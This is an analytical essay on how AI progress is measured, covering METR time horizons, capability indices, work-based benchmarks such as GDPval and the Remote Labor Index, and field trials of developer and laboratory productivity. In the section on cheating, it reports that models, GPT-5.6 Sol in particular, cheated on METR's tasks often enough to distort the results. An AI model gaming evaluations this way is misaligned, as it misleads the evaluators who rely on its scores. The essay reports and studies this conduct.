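In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, and she concluded that her forecast was much too low. But she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, and its interval is so wide that METR can't rule out that Opus 4.6 was no better than Opus 4.5.

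The measured growth rate depends on the start date. METR found that the longest time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold a year), every 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold) and every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold). The rate also depends on the choice of tasks. With the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or about 10-fold a year.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has called METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Extending the trend by two years gives a time horizon 13 times as long at the slowest of the three rates and about 300 times as long at the fastest.

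### When the tasks run out

METR could in principle keep its measure from saturating by adding longer tasks, but these are expensive to write and to time. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and added a warning to its chart that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

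Near that limit, the result depends heavily on how METR fits the curve. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised steep slopes, making every curve too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which inflates the horizon. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

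METR's formula can give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The real model occasionally fails an easy task, which makes the fitted curve shallower. Without those failures the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Neither 12 nor 9 hours is obviously the right figure for the long tasks.

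A few tasks can have just as much influence. Without the 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from five AI research problems, four of which Opus 4.6 solved far more often than Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR thinks Opus 4.6 may just be good at this type of problem.

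### One decision about cheating

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often when METR tested it in June 2026 that METR's estimate of its 50% horizon depended on how the cheating was counted. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted runs that cheated as failures, 71 hours under another method, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

A fairly small difference in success rates can produce this wide range. If Sol's curve had the same slope as Opus 4.6's, a 55% success rate on eight-hour tasks would correspond to a horizon of 11.3 hours, 79% to 71 hours, and 89% to 270 hours.

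Both higher figures also far exceed the length of METR's longest task. No model attempted a 71-hour task in this set, so that figure comes only from extending the curve. METR did not consider its estimates for Sol robust.

Counting every cheating run as a failure probably understates a model's ability, as it would have for Claude Opus 4.8 in Cursor's study, while counting these runs as successes clearly overstates it. The only good solution is to prevent the cheating and run the tasks again.

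### Objections to time horizons, and METR's replies

METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Its analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too long. METR calculates that correcting for this noise might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, but says the size of the correction is very uncertain.

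Another error works in the opposite direction. METR averages the times of successful human attempts only, which understates the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%, but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, unless METR's human testers were systematically better on the harder tasks, which the blogger couldn't check.

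The same proportional increase in human time may not always add the same difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the results of 26 models. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbed steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve was also better than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit.

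The post *How to game the METR plot* makes the more radical criticism that a steady exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic formula. This seems wrong because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the formula does not use the models' release dates, so the trend would go flat if models stopped improving. The post's better argument is that developers are actively trying to improve on the kind of task METR uses, since that effort would make horizons on these tasks grow faster than ability at other work.

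METR acknowledges that its tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, each with complete instructions and a result that a program can check. It adds that its human testers had no background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knows the code would often need less time. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. It expects horizons to vary enormously between fields, though it has found similar exponential growth in the other fields it has examined.

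In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that real work is so much messier than benchmark tasks that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading. He relies partly on OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

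If we take the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale and draw a curve through the two rates, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below the 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February, although the models come from different companies and the tasks also differ. This rough horizon still doubled about every five months. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds much slower growth between June and October than the forecasts predicted. At the 50% level, OpenAI's numbers fit quite well with METR's own view that horizons are much shorter on messy work but follow a broadly similar trend.

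METR has since begun to test less tidy work. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations for METR. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on the tasks that programs can check remained exponential. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

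The 50% success threshold is easy to criticize, since few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and that a few broken tasks would ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would never reach 99%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which has grown at a similar rate.

A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length can still succeed or fail consistently on individual tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon doesn't show which tasks the model completes reliably.

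### Whether benchmarks measure one ability

A single number for ability makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as they have across several years of models. When Epoch launched the ECI, it found that five more points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, although the ECI uses no data on human working time. At the ECI's growth rate of 14 points a year, that implies a doubling about every 130 days, very close to METR's figure for the period since 2023.

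This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because newer AI models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which makes all the benchmarks rise together. Differences between models of the same generation can be much less consistent across benchmarks. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but is far behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

Epoch's own work suggests that benchmark scores vary along more than one dimension. Its analysis "Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness" is named after a second pattern that sets Anthropic's Claude models apart. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* cites that analysis and replaces the single ability score with four, partly because some tests that are trivial for humans are hard for models. A model could then be ahead on one axis and behind on another, which a single ranking would hide.

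Two Stanford studies for the October 2026 Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) apply methods from psychological testing to AI benchmarks. TecnoAndroid reports that Sanmi Koyejo, Sang Truong and their colleagues examined 56 widely used benchmarks and found that the results contradicted each other. The researchers propose two checks. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should give different ones (discriminant validity). If two tests of "reasoning" rank models differently, averaging their scores doesn't show which test, if either, measures reasoning.

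The second study examines safety tests translated from English. A model may fail more often in another language because its safeguards are weaker there, or because the translation made the question unclear. The researchers split the score into the difficulty of the request, the model's general skill with languages and the gap between languages. Like Epoch, they use statistics to separate the model's effect on the score from the test's, but they don't merge the parts into one score.

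Many benchmark makers skip even simpler checks. *Measuring what Matters*, an Oxford-led review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that only about 16% came with a statistical test for comparing models. Combining benchmarks can reduce random error, but it can't make up for a missing definition of what they are supposed to measure.

### Whether the scale has equal steps

Many claims about AI progress depend on more than how models rank. A METR study of Anthropic's internal research, published on 5 November 2026, found that Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, had suggested using the scale to detect this kind of acceleration.

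The claim that progress has nearly doubled in speed assumes that every point on the scale represents the same amount of ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has this property. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, he writes, but one more point might be a trivial gain at one part of the scale and a huge leap at another. Epoch, however, describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

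The ECI and METR's horizon illustrate Lewis's point. The ECI has recently risen by a steady 14 points a year. Under Epoch's rule that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, that is about sevenfold growth in the horizon each year. The same models' progress therefore looks constant on one scale and explosive on the other, and no one can tell from the data which scale has equal steps.

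According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index behind its 1.9 figure covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It added that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The figure also depends on the index's scale. If a point near the top represents less ability than a point lower down, Anthropic's progress has accelerated by less than 1.9 times, though its newest models would still rank above its older ones.

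## Tests built from paid work

Programs can check only a small part of what people are paid to do. Sales presentations and logos, for example, have no answer key. Several newer benchmarks therefore use tasks from real jobs, and people judge the results as a client or colleague would.

### How OpenAI built GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation qualified if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital.

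Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product. An expert needs seven hours for the average task and several weeks for the longest.

For the 220 public tasks, other professionals from the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by models and humans, spending over an hour on each comparison. Every model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, so a model's score reflects 1,980 comparisons. But there are only five tasks per occupation, which is too few to show how good a model is at any one job. Graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. They could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

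### From near-parity to a clear lead

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result at launch, winning or tying against the professionals 47.6% of the time. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

Because a tie counts as a success, parity requires a score above 50%. If a share t of comparisons end in ties, two equally good professionals will each score 50% + t/2. Opus 4.1 was therefore slightly below parity. GPT-5.4 would be at parity only if 66% of its comparisons were ties, so graders very probably preferred its work more often than they preferred the professionals'.

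Artificial Analysis still ranks models on the same 220 tasks in its variant, GDPval-AA. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 144 points, so it should win about 70% of comparisons between the two, according to the newsletter *Claude Opus 4.6 pushes the envelope*. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* now ranks Claude Opus 5, from July, only 15th. Newer models therefore do better work than older ones, but because the ranking doesn't include human professionals, nobody can tell how far the best models have moved past the 83.0% reported in March.

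OpenAI writes the tasks, runs the comparisons and sells some of the models it compares. The first results don't suggest favouritism, since a rival's model won. But OpenAI also has the 1,100 unpublished tasks and the graders' written reasons for their choices, which could help it prepare its own models. Patwardhan and colleagues showed how easily a developer can use such feedback. Graders had often marked GPT-5 down for formatting, so the researchers wrote a single general prompt telling it to render its files as images and check the layout, which raised its win rate by five points.

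GDPval's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. The model gets all the information it needs at the start and submits its work once, with no chance to ask questions or make revisions. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, special software or communication with other people. They also found that models did worse when the instructions left out some of the context.

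### Real freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers on the job site Upwork and added a few dozen projects from elsewhere. The final 240 projects include architectural drawings, animations, video games and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private.

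An agent gets the freelancer's brief and input files. Three people then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. To pass, the agent's work must also satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so they were cheaper than average. GPT-5 passed 1.7%.

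The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement is expected when nearly all the work fails. Two people who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The agreement rate therefore doesn't show that evaluators can agree on which work is good. The researchers reduced this problem by checking every success a second time.

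The best automation rate rose to 16.1% by July 2026, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In October, IT Brew reported that the top OpenAI and Anthropic models did passable work about a fifth of the time. With 230 private projects, the 95% margin of error on the July score is about five percentage points. The rise since 2025 is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between July and October could be.

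Some of the rise in scores may come from agents producing more convincing fakes. Mazeika told IT Brew that an agent might use an image generator to imitate a 3D rendering. Evaluators in the original study spent an average of 11 minutes on each piece of work. No outside organisation seems to have repeated the evaluation. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists the scores but takes them from the creators' leaderboards.

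### GDPx and the search for information

On 2 November 2026, the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which it hopes will replace GDPval. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the firm's main complaint is that GDPval's prompts include every necessary detail, although finding those details is a large part of a real job. In one GDPx finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files.

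Agents can run for up to eight hours on each task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Where possible, each model ran in its developer's own harness, such as Claude Code for Opus.

The headline figure is an average over 11 equally weighted fields, from chip design to law. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini scored above zero in finance, so Opus, at 12% overall, must have averaged about 14.7% in the other nine (12 × 11/9). The law tasks may be very hard, but audits of coding benchmarks showed that tasks no model solves should also be checked for faults. According to Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, some fields award partial marks and others only a pass or fail, so the 12% is not the share of tasks that Opus finished.

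SemiAnalysis says safety filters, which block requests that look dangerous, lowered the scores of Opus and Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (whether a model follows its instructions and limits). Astra comes first if those three fields are excluded. Gemini led in biology, which SemiAnalysis attributes to looser filters. The full ranking makes sense for buyers, because a blocked request is a failure for a customer who needs the work done, but the lowered scores understate how dangerous a model would be without its filters.

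SemiAnalysis got the tasks from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, and low scores help advertise that data. The start-ups could also sell similar tasks to the companies whose models are tested, which would later raise scores without an equal gain on other work.

### Patches that maintainers would merge

In software, a colleague's acceptance is clearly defined because a project's maintainers either merge a patch or ask for changes. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (testing) reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

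As a control, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Standards differ between reviewers, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the model would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than with SWE-bench's automatic tests (standard error 2.7). Roughly half the patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the code or didn't fix the reported bug.

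METR's standard error does not include the uncertainty added by the adjustment. The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points. Across that range, the gap would be about 18 to 30 points, which is still large. METR also found that acceptance rose more slowly than test scores from one model to the next, but that result disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best of their time.

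The maintainers reviewed old issues without the automatic checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the problems. But its result does show that a model scoring 60% on SWE-bench Verified couldn't necessarily deliver finished repairs for 60% of bugs.

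### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, designed FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 private tasks developed with maintainers from 36 open-source projects. For each task, a maintainer wrote a list of criteria and marked as "blockers" those a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

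Ordinary tests check whether the patch works. The grading system also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, since a test that passes before the repair can't detect the bug. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much. A language model grades the patch for qualities such as readability. A model may also adapt the official tests to a patch's function names, which should prevent some of the unfair failures found in SWE-bench.

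One task is to write a helper function for warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed the helper. The maintainer had made this a blocking fault, so the patch scored zero.

Opus 4.8 had the best score in June 2026, with 13.4% on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks. It scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. Because these sets overlap, the results imply scores of about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks, 55% on the middle 50 and 13% on the hardest 50, assuming the same effort setting was best for each set. Cognition put the 13.4% first in its results, but it could instead have emphasized the model's high score on the easiest third of the benchmark.

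Cognition's claim about its grading is hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues first write that the false positive rate (the rate at which bad patches pass) is 81% lower than on SWE-bench Pro, and later that FrontierCode produces 81% fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. They also say that maintainers would approve any patch that meets the criteria. That claim calls for caution, because the maintainers in METR's control rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. Outsiders can't check the private tasks, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "Not enough info". Artificial Analysis nevertheless uses a later version of the benchmark in its index.

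### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagreed

In late 2025, models performed nearly as well as professionals on GDPval but scored close to zero on the Remote Labor Index. Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% on GDPval, 19 times the 2.5% that Manus scored on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval, but it was a newer model, so Opus 4.1 is the fairer comparison.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
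|---|---|---|
| Human working time | Mean 7 hours | Mean 28.9 hours, median 11.5 |
| Information supplied | Full instructions and files | Full brief and files |
| Files | Mostly office documents, with some design files, audio and video | Many 3D models, designs, videos, audio files and games |
| Standard of acceptance | Graders rank it at least as high as the professional's work | A reasonable client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's |
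| Partly successful work | Can win if the professional's version is worse | Fails |

Neither test leaves out much context, so missing context can't explain the gap. The freelancers supplied the briefs and files, and the researchers asked for anything missing. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) describe the tasks in both tests as well defined and relatively self-contained. They expect progress on these tasks to accompany real usefulness, but not to show that AI can take over whole professions. Missing context better explains the low scores on GDPx, where agents have to search for what they need.

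Task length explains only some of the gap. Half the freelance projects took less than 11.5 hours, so an agent that did as well on those as Opus 4.1 did on GDPval would have scored about 24% even if it failed all the longer ones. If success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's time-horizon curve for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that succeeds on 47.6% of seven-hour tasks should succeed on about 28% of 29-hour tasks. That curve is for a later model and is based mostly on software tasks, but it would have to be four times as steep to bring the rate down to 2.5%.

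The stricter standard of acceptance probably matters too. A model can win on GDPval with work that no client would accept, as long as the professional's version is worse. In METR's study of code, scores fell by a little under half when human acceptance replaced automatic tests. A similar cut would reduce 28% to about 16%, still more than six times Manus's score. The comparison is rough because a maintainer and a freelancer's client look for different things.

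An all-or-nothing score can also hide progress. In a separate comparison of which agent came closer to finishing each project, Manus was rated 98 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, enough to win about 64% of their contests, although the difference in their automation rates amounted to only about four projects. But few of the failures seem to have been close to acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing or malformed parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the project called for eight minutes.

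The evidence best supports explaining the gap by differences in the types of files and work. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did well on reports, code for interactive charts, logos and some sound editing. They did badly on architecture and games, where they had to look at their work or try it out to find the mistakes. GPT-5's formatting errors on GDPval were a milder form of the same weakness, and its results improved when the researchers told it to look at its own files. Office documents make up much of GDPval but only a small part of the Remote Labor Index, which also leaves out back-end programming because evaluators couldn't judge it easily in a web browser. But the account of which freelance projects succeeded is qualitative, so it doesn't establish how many points of the gap came from the type of work. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the same agents on written and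 visual projects of equal length, with the same standard of acceptance.

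## What happened when the models were put to work

The Remote Labor Index and METR's study of merged patches evaluated work that agents did alone. Most people use a model as a helper, so its value depends on how much more it helps them get done. To measure that, researchers have to compare people who have a model with people who don't, or the same people before and after they start using one.

### METR's trials with experienced programmers

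AI tools made programmers 21% to 56% faster in experiments with set exercises, such as writing a basic web server that had to pass visible tests. Those exercises resemble benchmark items. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the gain carried over to real work.

In one study, 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years listed 246 bugs and features they wanted to work on. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Most of those who could use it chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models available between February and June 2025. One task was to repair a function that treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The programmer expected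 this to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip ruled out AI, and the repair took 24 minutes.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The trial had only sixteen participants, and they timed themselves. They knew their projects well, and the average project had 1.1 million lines of code, both of which made it hard for a model to help. The results are out of date as a measure of current tools, because the time horizons of the leading models have grown many times longer since then. But the trial still shows that experienced users can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time.

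METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided any task that would take AI two hours and a human 20. Suppose all tasks take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for a third of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 17%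 of the time overall, but a trial in which developers hold back that third will measure no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some developers away. Other developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but can't say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, used assumptions chosen to favour AI and estimated a 20% speedup, compared with about 6% in METR's data as a whole.

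A participant in the first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they could believe AI had slowed them down in early 2025, but found it much harder to believe that newer models would. They may well be right, though the first trial gives a reason to be wary of such impressions.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company would measure productivity by merged pull requests, which are code changes accepted into its projects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers first used Cursor and later mostly Anthropic's Claude Code, and the study period includes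 the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted the tools, and the rest of the gain built up over months of use. The size of the effect is uncertain, because different statistical methods put the average gain after adoption between 14% and 42%.

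A public target tempts developers to split one change into several pull requests. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But AI tools can write more code than necessary, so larger pull requests don't prove developers accomplished more.

The study's main weakness is that developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with many new projects and no limit on spending. Over nine months, its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

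The researchers also could not tell whether models with better benchmark scores produced larger gains. Output rose after each of three Claude releases, but it rose just as much after a fake release date that they had inserted as a check.

### From code to finished software

Pull requests are an intermediate step between writing code and publishing a program. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured what happens at each stage of that process. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026, and used Microsoft's internal records to help identify when each one adopted an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

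Autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. The addition of agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140%, and agents that work unsupervised brought it to 180%. The gain was much smaller for finished software:

| Output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
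| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The researchers explain the pattern with a formula in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both have equal weight, which is a simplification, the formula for one stage becomes

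output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays at its starting level, doubling the supply of code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%. This explains how a tool can be extremely good at one stage of the work and still have a modest effect on the final product.

The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

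This study isn't a randomised trial either, and a developer might adopt a tool just as a busy period begins. The researchers checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools that don't use AI. The researchers mostly studied public projects, so the results may not hold for software that companies write for themselves. The 30% figure may also understate the gain, since a release with twice as many new features still counts as one release.

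These results are compatible with those from the company that set out to double its output. The company's figure of 2.09 is for pull requests, where Demirer and colleagues also found a large increase. Nobody measured how much of the company's extra code reached customers or whether they used it.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experimental planning and troubleshooting. This has raised concern that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make beginners more successful in a real laboratory.

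From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together represent producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the web, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual safety filters. The researchers chose these models for their results on biology benchmarks, such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

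The main outcome was success at the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

So few people succeeded that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the observed rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the models were useless, but it shows that they didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists.

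Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

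The benchmarks and the trial measure different things. Experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language, and the test ends with the model's answer. A beginner in the trial had to know what to ask, recognize wrong answers and carry out the steps by hand. In one task, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. The trial doesn't show how much the models of 2026 could help a beginner, because they are much more capable than the ones it tested.

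### Why the gains were smaller than the scores suggest

Human review is the best-documented obstacle. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total had tripled, the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Automated reviews filled much of the gap, but pull requests labelled as AI-written still took about 20% longer to merge after a human first looked at them.

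It is less clear whether weaker review let more faults through. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, but that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data from the software vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than output. Researchers also disagree about whether AI-written code needs more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code, while He and colleagues found no increase.

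Open-source AI projects show a similar but less certain decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, but the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

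Unstated context also limits what a model can contribute. Programmers in METR's first trial said that AI didn't know the unwritten rules and history of their projects, and it slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. A study by He and colleagues found a gain of 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. Older projects have more unwritten knowledge but also use older technology, and the study can't show which accounts for the difference. A benchmark item usually comes with everything the model needs, so benchmark scores don't reflect this problem.

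When a model's answers are inconsistent, someone has to spend time checking all of them. Suppose a person needs time T to do a task alone, and time r to instruct a model and check its work. The model succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the person does the task from scratch. On average, the task takes r + (1 − p)T, so using the model saves time only if r is less than pT. If the model completes an hour-long task in half of its attempts, instructing and checking must take less than 30 minutes. Benchmarks measure p but not r, so their scores alone don't show whether a model saves time.

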